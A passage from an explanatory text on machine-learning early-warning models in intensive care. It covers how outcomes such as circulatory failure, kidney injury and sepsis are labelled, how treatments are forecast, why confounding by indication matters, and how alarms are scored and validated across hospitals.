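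Londschien and colleagues use a simpler hourly version with an eight-hour window, as does *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), which describes a warning system built on the Bern data. If Mrs Keller's lactate stays at 2.4 after hour 5 and her pressure stays just above 65 until the norepinephrine starts, she enters circulatory failure in hour 14. With an eight-hour window, her label is yes from the end of hour 6. With a 12-hour window, it is yes from the end of hour 2, when her pressure was 73, her lactate was 1.7 and nothing in her circulation looked alarming. The longer window gives staff more time, but the model must detect much fainter signs.

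In this example, the drug completes the definition. If the patient's doctor had started norepinephrine in hour 10, she would have "failed" four hours earlier in the same physical condition. If nobody had repeated the lactate test in hour 5, the old value of 1.7 would have been carried forward and she might never have failed. A label for deterioration therefore still depends partly on what staff decide to give and measure.

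### Why hours already in failure have no label

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hourly records, a model has to predict whether the patient will be in failure in the next hour. The patient is already in failure in 100 of these hours, and the failure continues after 90 of them. In the other 900 the patient is stable, and a new failure follows 20 of them. A rule that repeats the patient's current state would have an AUROC of about 0.90, because it ranks 90 of the 110 hours followed by failure above nearly all the hours that are not. But it would miss all 20 new failures, the only ones that staff do not already know about. If the 100 hours of existing failure are excluded, the rule's AUROC falls to 0.5.

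If a recent lactate test is missing, the record may not show whether a failure has ended. When the last known state was failure and failure appears again within the window, Londschien and colleagues drop the hour because both are probably part of the same episode. They keep only hours that could show a change from stable to unstable.

Short interruptions can also create false onsets. Yèche and colleagues define respiratory failure as a ratio below 300 mmHg between the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. If the ratio rises above this limit for less than four hours between two longer failures, they treat the whole period as one failure.

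By this definition, 83% of the Bern patients had respiratory failure at some point, and respiratory failure was present at 62% of all time points. Excluding those time points leaves 5.6 million for training, compared with 14.1 million for circulatory failure. The exclusion is necessary, but it means the model is trained on the healthier part of each stay.

### Kidney injury and sepsis

For kidneys, most researchers use the criteria of KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an organisation that writes international guidelines. As BMJ Best Practice lists them, a patient has acute kidney injury if any of these is true:

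- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline, with the rise known or presumed to have happened within seven days
- urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours

Mrs Keller's creatinine was 1.3 mg/dl on arrival. She already has a kidney injury if her usual level is 0.8, a ratio of about 1.6, but not if it is 1.2. Her ICU record does not contain the earlier value, so researchers have to estimate it, and different estimates produce different labels. Londschien and colleagues avoid some of the borderline cases by predicting only stage 3, the most severe. They use a window of 48 hours because kidneys fail more slowly than the circulation. Stage 3 also includes patients who receive dialysis or a similar treatment, so the label again depends partly on a decision by the staff.

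The criteria for acute kidney injury may soon change. KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* describes a 2026 draft that would be the first major update since 2012. Under the draft, abnormal kidney structure would count as well as abnormal function, and the evidence for it would include new biomarkers. Existing ICU databases probably contain few of these biomarkers.

Sepsis is harder to label because no test can confirm it. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, define it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. In practice, patients meet this definition if they have a suspected infection and their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by at least two points. The score gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation,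 consciousness and kidneys.

Mrs Keller gets one point for her creatinine in hour 1 and another when her mean arterial pressure drops below 70 in hour 3. (Her table lacks the entries to score her lungs and consciousness.) Singer and colleagues allow a starting score of zero for patients with no known organ problems, so she would meet the threshold in hour 3. Once norepinephrine has run for an hour, her points for circulation go from one to three or four, depending on the dose, so the treatment is part of the definition, as it is for circulatory failure.

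No single entry in the records marks a suspected infection. In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) inferred one when staff both took a sample of blood, urine or another body fluid to look for microbes and gave antibiotics. If the antibiotics came first, the sample had to follow within 24 hours. If the sample came first, the antibiotics had to follow within 72 hours. They dated the infection from the earlier of the two, then looked for organ dysfunction from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it.

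Blood cultures were positive in only 5% to 19% of the cases studied. Many infections never reach the blood, so a negative culture doesn't necessarily mean the suspicion was wrong, but the label clearly depends on when a doctor became worried. A model that predicts sepsis may partly be predicting that someone will order a culture. The public Bern data leave out body fluid sampling, so it is difficult to build this label from them. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) introduced new thresholds and added modern treatments to the score, so future sepsis labels may differ from those in the studies so far.

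### Forecasting five treatments

Suresh and colleagues predicted treatments directly. They used the first ICU stay of each MIMIC-III patient aged 15 or over, if it lasted between 12 and 240 hours. The treatments were invasive ventilation (through a tube), non-invasive ventilation (usually through a mask), vasopressors, and crystalloid and colloid fluid boluses. A crystalloid is a salt solution, while a colloid also contains larger molecules such as proteins.

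The models received six hours of data, skipped a gap of six hours and predicted what would happen in the following four. For Mrs Keller, hours 1 to 6 would be the input and hours 13 to 16 the prediction window. Each prediction window belongs to one of four classes: onset if the treatment starts, weaning if it stops, staying on or staying off. Her norepinephrine starts in hour 14, so the correct class for vasopressors is onset. Boluses are too brief to be weaned, so for them the models only predicted whether one would be given. Sliding the windows along every stay produced 1,154,101 examples.

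The inputs included 29 vital signs and laboratory values, the time of day, a few fixed characteristics such as age, and whether the patient was already receiving the treatment. A program also summarised the clinical notes as the proportion devoted to each of 50 topics.

Suresh and colleagues compared an LSTM with a convolutional network, using logistic regression as the baseline. The LSTM had two layers of 512 cells and made its prediction from the hidden state after the sixth hour. The convolutional network applied 64 filters at each of three widths (3, 4 and 5 hours) in parallel, then passed their outputs through two fully connected layers. Training gave extra weight to the rare classes.

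They also tried the LSTM with values cut into coarse bins. For each variable, they calculated how many standard deviations a value lay from the average, rounded this to a whole number between −4 and 4 and gave each number its own column. If the average heart rate were 85 with a standard deviation of 15, then 87 and 89 would both fall into bin 0, and 104 into bin 1. If nobody had measured the heart rate, all its columns would be zero.

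| Treatment and class | Share of windows | Logistic regression | LSTM, raw values | LSTM, bins | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation: onset | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Ventilation: weaning | 1.7% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Ventilation: staying on | 18.0% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Ventilation: staying off | 79.8% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Vasopressor: onset | 0.8% | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
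| Vasopressor: weaning | 1.6% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Vasopressor: staying on | 11.4% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Vasopressor: staying off | 86.2% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Non-invasive ventilation: onset | 2.4% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Non-invasive ventilation: weaning | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Non-invasive ventilation: staying on | 24.6% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
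| Non-invasive ventilation: staying off | 69.5% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Colloid bolus: onset | 0.3% | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Crystalloid bolus: onset | 2.2% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The model columns show AUROCs, each comparing one class with all the others. A warning would matter most for ventilation onset, which makes up only 0.5% of the windows, or roughly 5,800. But 13,828 of the patients were on a ventilator at some point. Most of them must have started ventilation before the first prediction window opened, 12 hours into the stay, and a model with this design cannot predict those onsets.

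Replacing raw values with bins raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75 for ventilation onset and from 0.52 to 0.72 for colloid bolus onset, the two rarest classes. Suresh and colleagues suggest that rounding removes small fluctuations, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the few onsets it is trained on. The binned version also marks missing measurements with empty columns, whereas the raw version had the gaps filled in. The experiment changed both things at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The GRU in the experiments of Che and colleagues also improved with information about missing values, so this information may well explain much of the gain.

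### Why staying on is easy

The network knows whether the patient is on a ventilator, and few patients change within a few hours. Consider a rule that uses only this fact. If we ignore the patients who change during the gap, the shares in the table are enough to calculate its AUROC for each class. For onset, the rule ranks patients who are off the ventilator above those who are on it. An onset then ties with the 79.8% of windows in which the patient stays off, and ranks above the 19.7% in which the patient begins on the ventilator:

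AUROC = (19.7 + 0.5 × 79.8) / 99.5 ≈ 0.60

| Ventilation class | Rule that knows only the current state | LSTM, bins |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Weaning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Staying on | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Staying off | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The high scores for weaning, staying on and staying off are therefore no evidence that the network could predict a change. The score for weaning is high mainly because most of the comparison patients were not on a ventilator. With raw values, the LSTM scored 0.61 for onset, hardly better than the rule, and only the version with bins clearly learned something about who would need a ventilator.

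Averaging the AUROC over the four classes hides how poorly onset is predicted. For ventilation with raw values, Suresh and colleagues report a mean of 0.86, but the AUROC for onset was 0.61.

The logistic regression results also look odd. The AUROC for staying on a ventilator was 0.50, which is chance level, even though the current state was among the inputs. Wang and colleagues repeated the task on 34,472 MIMIC-III patients, leaving out the notes and adding a random forest, and their logistic regression reached 0.98 for the same class. The earlier baseline was probably badly fitted, so the networks' large lead over it is weak evidence that they perform better.

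| Model | Ventilation onset | Vasopressor onset |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.684 |
| LSTM | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Convolutional network | 0.722 | 0.694 |
| Random forest | 0.871 | 0.716 |

The forest was far better at predicting ventilation onset, but the models performed similarly for vasopressors. Wang and colleagues tuned the forest and the logistic regression for this task but copied the networks' settings from Suresh and colleagues, which gave the forest an advantage. Still, settings alone seem unlikely to explain the gap of 0.15 for ventilation onset.

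### What the networks relied on

Suresh and colleagues tested the LSTM by occlusion. They replaced one input at a time with random noise and measured how far the AUROC fell. A large fall means the network relied on that input.

The five most important inputs for predicting both the start and the end of ventilation were blood acidity, sodium, lactate, haemoglobin and potassium. The network also used the patient's level of consciousness to predict the start. Potassium and the share of red cells in the blood mattered for predicting vasopressor onset. Topics from the notes were more important than most measurements for predicting non-invasive ventilation and fluid boluses. Suresh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have more discretion over these milder treatments, so the reasons for them appear more in staff notes than in measurements.

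The time of day helped predict when vasopressors and non-invasive ventilation would be stopped. The timing of patients' physical recovery is unlikely to explain this. Suresh and colleagues say that patients may stay on a treatment longer than necessary, perhaps until someone reviews them.

If two inputs carry the same information, occluding either one may hardly affect the AUROC, even if the network relies heavily on both. Occlusion can also show only that the network uses an input, not that the input affects the patient's need for treatment.

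The ten patients to whom the convolutional network gave the highest chance of ventilation onset had faster breathing and heart rates and lower oxygen saturation than the ten with the lowest. But when Suresh and colleagues adjusted an artificial record to make the predicted chance as high as possible, the breathing rate in the record fell. Both patterns are medically plausible, since a patient may breathe fast and then tire. The researchers point out, however, that such an artificial record need not resemble any real patient.

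### Treatment given and treatment needed

The importance of the time of day hints at a wider objection to training on past treatments. The argument goes like this:

1. The label records what the staff did.
2. What they did depended on the patient's condition and also on local policy, such as how early they use a ventilator and how many are free.
3. Training rewards the model for matching the label, whatever the reasons behind it.
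4. At a single hospital, the policy is much the same for everyone, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of the patient's condition.
5. The model therefore predicts whether this hospital would treat the patient, which may differ from whether the patient needs the treatment.

The argument is convincing, but its importance depends on the treatment. Almost any hospital would ventilate a patient who stops breathing, so habit and need largely coincide. They differ most for borderline patients, for whom advice would also be most useful.

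Suppose two hospitals treat patients whose records are identical for six hours. The first hospital uses ventilators early, while the second first tries a strong flow of oxygen through the nose. Of every 100 such patients, the first ventilates 60 and the second ventilates 20. A model trained at the first hospital should predict 60%, a model trained at the second should predict 20%, and each would be right for its own hospital. But the patients' need for a ventilator is the same at both hospitals, so neither percentage measures that need. Training a model on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals would not help, because without the hospital as an input it would predict 40% and be wrong at both.

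The first hospital's model could still rank the second hospital's patients well, even though its percentages would be far too high. This could happen if both hospitals ventilate their sickest patients first and differ only in how sick a patient must be before they do so.

The objection matters less when predictions are used to plan resources. *Clairvoyance* (2023), which describes software for medical time series, notes that many ICUs are close to full and that delays in admission are linked to higher mortality. A manager judging whether there will be enough ventilators tonight needs to know what the local doctors will do, so for that purpose local habit is part of what the model should predict. Wang and colleagues add that staff need time to assemble a team or fetch drugs and equipment, so advance notice would be useful even if it did not influence the doctors' decision.

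This reply justifies using the forecast for planning at the hospital whose habits the model learned, but not treating a patient because the forecast is high. If staff did that, the model would reinforce whatever the hospital already does, including its mistakes. This is a concern for vasopressors, since Suresh and colleagues note that there is no robust evidence that these drugs improve outcomes.

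### Why a risk is not a treatment effect

Predicting death or organ failure avoids some of these problems, but past treatment also affects those outcomes. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure at every hospital. Doctors give these drugs to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them are more likely to die, and the strength of this association depends on the hospital's treatment policy. This is called confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

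Here are 1,000 invented patients for whom a drug lowers the risk of death.

| | Severely ill | Less ill | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 64 of 160 died (40%) | 1 of 40 died (2.5%) | 65 of 200 died (32.5%) |
| Without the drug | 20 of 40 died (50%) | 38 of 760 died (5%) | 58 of 800 died (7.3%) |

In both groups, fewer patients died with the drug. But across all patients, those who received it died more than four times as often, because most of them were severely ill. A model given data on the drug but not on severity would correctly associate the drug with a higher risk of death. Its forecasts could be accurate, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from them that stopping the drug would reduce the risk.

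Giving the model more information about severity helps, since the comparison within each column shows the drug's effect in the right direction. But doctors also act on things that the records may not contain, such as how exhausted a patient looks. A randomised trial solves this problem by assigning the drug at random, so the two groups are equally ill on average.

To decide whether to give a treatment, a doctor needs to know the difference between the patient's risk with it and without it. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of one of these risks is not enough. Suppose two patients each have a 40% risk of dying without a certain drug, and the drug would lower the first patient's risk to 20% but leave the second's at 40%. An ordinary risk model ranks them equally, although only the first should get the drug. The difference can't be observed directly, because the records contain at most one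 of the two outcomes for each patient.

Low risks can mislead in the same way. If doctors usually treat patients promptly when they see a certain pattern, many of those patients will never go into failure, and the model will learn that the pattern is fairly safe. By hour 20, Mrs Keller may have a steady blood pressure and a low predicted risk of death because she is receiving norepinephrine. Stopping the drug because of the low prediction could bring the danger back.

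## How warnings are scored

The system alerts staff when a predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds and does not depend on how rare the event is. But staff work with a single threshold, and the rarer the event, the larger the share of alerts that will be false.

### Why a good ranking can give a useless alarm

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that a model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the model does not flag. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% has an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That is about the same as the best LSTM for predicting death within 24 hours in the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues.

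| Assessments that precede an event | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (500) | 400 | 1,425 | 21.9% |
| 1% (100) | 80 | 1,485 | 5.1% |
| 0.5% (50) | 40 | 1,493 | 2.6% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the event. If p is the share of assessments that precede an event, then

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

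The model is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one staff would get 37 false alerts for every true one. That row's event rate, 0.5%, matches the rate of ventilation onset in the data of Suresh and colleagues. For half of the alerts to be true at that rate, the model could wrongly flag only 40 of the 9,950 other assessments, a specificity of 99.6%.

### The precision-recall area

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

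In the earlier example of six patients, the two who needed a vasopressor ranked first and third. Flagging only patient A catches half of the cases with a precision of 1. Catching Mrs Keller too means flagging patient B, so precision falls to 2/3. The precision-recall area is the average of these two precisions, 0.83. If there were ten identical copies of each patient who did not need the drug, the AUROC would still be 0.875. But catching Mrs Keller would bring ten false alerts, for a precision of 2/12, and the precision-recall area would drop to 0.58.

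Random ranking gives an area about equal to the share of cases, here 0.33 for the small group and 0.05 for the large one. An area of 0.4 may therefore be poor for a common event and excellent for a rare one. One normalised form sets chance to 0 and a perfect ranking to 1:

normalised area = (area − share of cases) / (1 − share of cases)

This gives 0.75 for the small group and 0.56 for the large one. Normalising therefore makes it easier to see how far a model is above chance, but it does not make results comparable between hospitals where the event is common and those where it is rare.

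### Calibration

Neither area depends on whether the risks are correct as percentages. A model is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the event. To measure this, researchers fit a line between the predicted and the observed log odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

log odds observed = a + b × log odds predicted

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A negative intercept, usually estimated with the slope fixed at 1, means the predicted risks are too high overall. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted its training data too closely.

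| Predicted risk | Observed if a = −0.69, b = 1 | Observed if a = 0, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% |

Counting each rare onset many times during training is common, but it can make the predicted risks too high overall. If each onset counts 50 times, the predicted odds come out about 50 times too high, and a true risk of 0.5% becomes a prediction of about 20%. Anyone who trains a network this way has to correct its risks before showing them to doctors as percentages.

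### Scoring by hour, by patient or by event

With an eight-hour window, Mrs Keller's label for circulatory failure is positive at the end of every hour from 6 to 13. One alarm at the end of hour 6 might be all her doctor needs, but hourly scoring would count it as one hit and seven misses. Another patient, whose circulation fails in the second hour of the stay, has only one positive hour. A model that flagged all eight of Mrs Keller's positive hours and missed the other patient would catch 89% of the positive hours but only half of the events.

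A model's measured performance can depend on whether it is scored once per hospital visit or at every hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored one commercial sepsis model both ways on 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston, most of them outside intensive care. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% when scored once per visit, but an AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4% when scored at every hour.

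The score per visit used the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole visit if the patient never had sepsis. It therefore left out any false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days, so most of the comparison patients had little time to set off a false alarm. Both problems made the score per visit too favourable, although the hourly score has the weakness shown by Mrs Keller's case.

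Event-based scoring comes closer to what staff experience. It measures the share of events preceded by at least one alarm (event recall), how early the alarm came, the share of alarms that preceded an event (alarm precision) and the number of false alarms per patient per day. The system also needs a rule for suppressing repeat alarms, because a model that updates its risk estimate every five minutes could otherwise raise 96 alarms in eight hours.

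Silencing a model after each alarm can suppress a true alarm that follows a false one. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced the model for eight hours after each alarm, its hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still recommends silencing for the same model because it raises so many alerts. Both concerns are reasonable, so researchers should test a model together with the silencing rule that the hospital will use.

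### Circulatory failure in Bern

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020) scored a warning system this way in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*. The preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, describes the design in detail. The data came from 36,098 admissions to the Bern ICU, with 45,886 episodes of circulatory failure in 11,046 patients. Every five minutes, boosted trees used 500 summaries of 112 variables to estimate the risk of failure within the next eight hours. The researchers also tried recurrent networks, which did worse. Only 3.1% of time points had a positive label.

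The system raised an alarm when the risk passed a threshold, then stayed silent for 30 minutes. If the patient went into failure and recovered during that time, the system could raise alarms again immediately. An event counted as caught if an alarm came between eight hours and five minutes before it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Events caught | 90% |
| Events caught more than two hours ahead | 82% |
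| Alarms followed by an event | 30% |
| Alarms per patient and hour | 0.05 |
| AUROC, by time point | 0.94 |
| Precision-recall area, by time point | 0.47 |
| Precision-recall area, by alarm and event | 0.63 |

At 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, a nurse with one patient would get an alarm about every 20 hours. A doctor responsible for all 60 beds of the Bern unit would get three an hour, about two of them false. An alarm rate that the nurse finds acceptable could therefore exhaust the doctor.

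For comparison, Hyland and colleagues built a small decision tree that used only the latest blood pressure, lactate and drug dose. Its AUROC was 0.88, fairly close to the full system's 0.94, but its precision-recall area by time point was only 0.25. The full system was clearly better than the simple rule, by more than the difference in AUROC suggests.

The lead times are harder to interpret. The first alarm came on average 2 hours 32 minutes before the failure. If 82% of events had an alarm more than two hours ahead, nearly all of those alarms must have come only slightly earlier than two hours before the failure, which would be surprising with an eight-hour window. The two figures may have been counted differently.

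The system's performance also varied with time since admission and type of patient. It caught over 95% of the events in the first eight hours after admission, but about 83% of those after the first day. Among neurosurgical patients, 8% of the alarms were correct. Doctors often keep these patients' blood pressure high to supply the brain, and an injured brain can raise lactate by itself, so these patients can meet the definition of circulatory failure without being in shock.

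An alarm counted as false if staff noticed the danger and prevented the failure, so the true precision may be higher than 30%. Past records cannot show how often this happened.

When the researchers tested a smaller version of the model on the Boston data, only 1.8% of the labels were positive, compared with 3.1% in Bern. They rescaled the precision to Bern's rate to make the comparison fairer. For a model with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, this correction would raise a precision of 20% to about 30%. Staff in Boston would still experience the uncorrected precision.

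### Lungs and kidneys

The same group later built similar systems to predict respiratory failure (Hüser, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *RMS*) and kidney injury (Lyu, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*).

| | Circulation | Lungs | Kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm is correct if the event follows within | 8 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Silence after an alarm | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
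| Patients with at least one event | about 31% | 44% | 50% |
| Events caught | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Alarms followed by an event | 30% | 45% | 49% |

The respiratory warning system had a lower AUROC than the circulatory one (0.84 against 0.94), but a larger share of its alarms were correct. That does not make it the better model, because respiratory failure was more common, the period in which an alarm could prove correct was three times as long, and the threshold allowed more missed events.

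Hüser and colleagues' system gave earlier warnings, flagging 65% of the respiratory failures at least ten hours ahead. On days without respiratory failure, it raised two-thirds fewer false alarms than a simple threshold on the ratio of oxygen saturation to oxygen supplied. It relied mainly on continuous oxygen readings and ventilator data, whereas the earlier system for predicting circulatory failure depended heavily on occasional lactate tests.

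The paper also reports good calibration. One of its models, which predicts whether a patient will need the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, had a Brier score of 0.078. This is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. About 11% of tube removals failed, and giving every patient a risk of 11% would score about 0.099, so the model improved on that by about a fifth.

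Lyu and colleagues defined kidney injury by low urine output as well as rising creatinine, which raised the share of patients counted as having an injury from 16% to 50%. If they had used creatinine alone, many alarms before the additional injuries would have been scored as false. They also compared boosted trees with an LSTM, scoring both by event. When each model caught 80% of injuries, both had a precision of 49%. The trees raised 0.74 false alarms per patient per day and the LSTM raised 0.88. The LSTM's figure had an uncertainty of 0.28, so the difference may be due to chance.

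Treatment caused some of the errors. In a comparison of patients with similar risk, fluids and the diuretic furosemide slightly reduced later kidney injury, but the trees linked both to a higher risk. This is confounding by indication again. The share of alarms that were false was slightly higher among treated patients (53%) than among untreated patients (51%).

### Warnings that come after treatment has begun

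Ordinary scoring can credit a model with an early warning that partly repeats a doctor's suspicion. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. A model that has antibiotics among its inputs raises its risk estimate at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. The scoring counts this as a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, although it came 20 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis.

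*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's accuracy came from such late predictions. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model, a logistic regression sold by the records company Epic, was the first version of the one that Tuttle and colleagues tested. For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that staff had recognised possible sepsis.

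| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so picking patients at random would have done about as well. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the criteria were met, so most of the seemingly early warnings could have followed the doctors' actions.

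The drop may also be due to a lack of data. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use orders as inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the commercial model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore seems to explain much of the drop, and reliance on the doctors' orders some of the rest.

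The scoring method may also have contributed to the poor result. It used each patient's highest prediction, but half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours and so had few predictions, while many other patients had days of them. A lactate test is also weak evidence that a doctor has recognised sepsis, but when only antibiotics and fluids counted as recognition, the AUROC was still poor, at 0.55.

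These patients came from the whole hospital, and the model was neither a recurrent nor a convolutional network, but the problem can affect any model that uses treatments or test orders as inputs. Under the Bern definition, a patient on norepinephrine with normal lactate is not yet in circulatory failure. If lactate then rises, an alarm raised before the rise counts as correct even though treatment had already started.

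A sepsis warning may be too late even if it comes before the formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual prediction window at 4 to 24 hours. A warning four hours before onset would come, on average, three hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

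### Net benefit

None of these measures tells a hospital how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more event. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, makes that choice explicit. Doctors first decide at what risk t they would want to act. If they would act at a risk of 10%, they accept nine false alarms for each event caught, and each false alarm costs one-ninth of what a caught event is worth:

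net benefit = true alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of assessments. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero. The model with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity has these values per 10,000 assessments, in units of events caught.

| Assessments that precede an event | Doctors accept 9 false alerts per event (t = 10%) | Doctors accept 49 (t = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 242 | 371 |
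| 1% | −85 | 50 |
| 0.5% | −126 | 10 |

If only 1% of assessments precede an event, this alarm is worse than no alarm at a threshold of t = 10% but useful at t = 2%. The lower threshold might suit an alert for a nurse to check the patient, while an alert that prompts treatment with a risky drug would need a higher one. A model should also have a higher net benefit than alerting for everyone. When 5% of assessments precede an event and t = 2%, alerting for everyone has a net benefit of 306, not far below the model's 371.

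An alarm has a positive net benefit exactly when its positive predictive value is higher than t. The circulatory alarm system in Bern would therefore benefit doctors who accept more than about 2.4 false alarms per true one. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting a positive predictive value of 60% as a meaningful compromise, which even the kidney alarm system does not reach.

Net benefit counts an event caught five minutes ahead the same as one caught six hours ahead, and it assumes that catching the event helps the patient. The result also depends on which predictions are counted. With t = 10%, the sepsis model's net benefit, calculated from the Michigan figures, is about 160 per 10,000 stays if all its predictions count, and about −110 if only those made before treatment do.

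## How much accuracy is lost at another hospital

Most of the scores in the studies above come from internal validation, the easiest kind of test, which uses new patients from the same hospital and years as the training data. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital, so it can show whether the model still works after the staff, drugs or computer system have changed. External validation tests the model on patients from another hospital.

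The organisers of the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis, hid a third hospital's data from the entrants so that nobody could adjust a model to its patients, even by accident. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite the challenge when they warn that a model may rely on one hospital's testing habits and do worse elsewhere.

### Comparing with the score at home or with a local model

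A sepsis model that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on Boston patients, a gain of 0.020. A local model, meaning one trained at the target hospital, reached 0.824 on Boston patients, 0.055 higher than the eICU model. The 0.055 difference is the loss that matters to a hospital choosing between the two models.

The score at the home hospital is misleading because the AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this effect can be seen. The study used boosted trees to predict whether a patient who leaves the ICU will return or die within seven days. The data came from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals that already use a commercial model of this kind.

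| Trained at | Tested at Maasstad | Tested at OLVG | Tested at Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Maasstad and OLVG together | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

At Amsterdam UMC, the Maasstad model scored only 0.012 less than at home, but 0.068 less than the local model.

About half of the patients at Amsterdam UMC had come to the ICU after heart surgery. Only 2.2% of them returned or died, compared with 9.2% of the others. A rule that ranked all other patients as higher risk than the heart surgery patients would have an AUROC of about 0.66 there and 0.62 at OLVG. At Maasstad, which does no heart surgery, its AUROC would be 0.5. The local models also scored highest at Amsterdam UMC and lowest at Maasstad, so the task was probably easier at Amsterdam UMC partly because of its mix of patients.

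Heart surgery patients also help explain why the OLVG model was less accurate than the local model at Amsterdam UMC. Its AUROC was 0.756 among these patients and 0.661 among the others, each only about 0.02 below the local model's, but the gap over all patients was 0.060. The OLVG model gave the heart surgery patients an average risk of 8.5%, almost four times the true rate, so it ranked many of them above patients who were in more danger. A calibration error in one group can therefore lower the AUROC for the whole hospital, even if the model ranks patients well within each group.

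The size of the loss agrees with earlier work. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU*, tested a model from one centre at another hospital. Its AUROC there was 0.72, rising to 0.79 after they retrained the model on local patients.

### Networks moved between four databases

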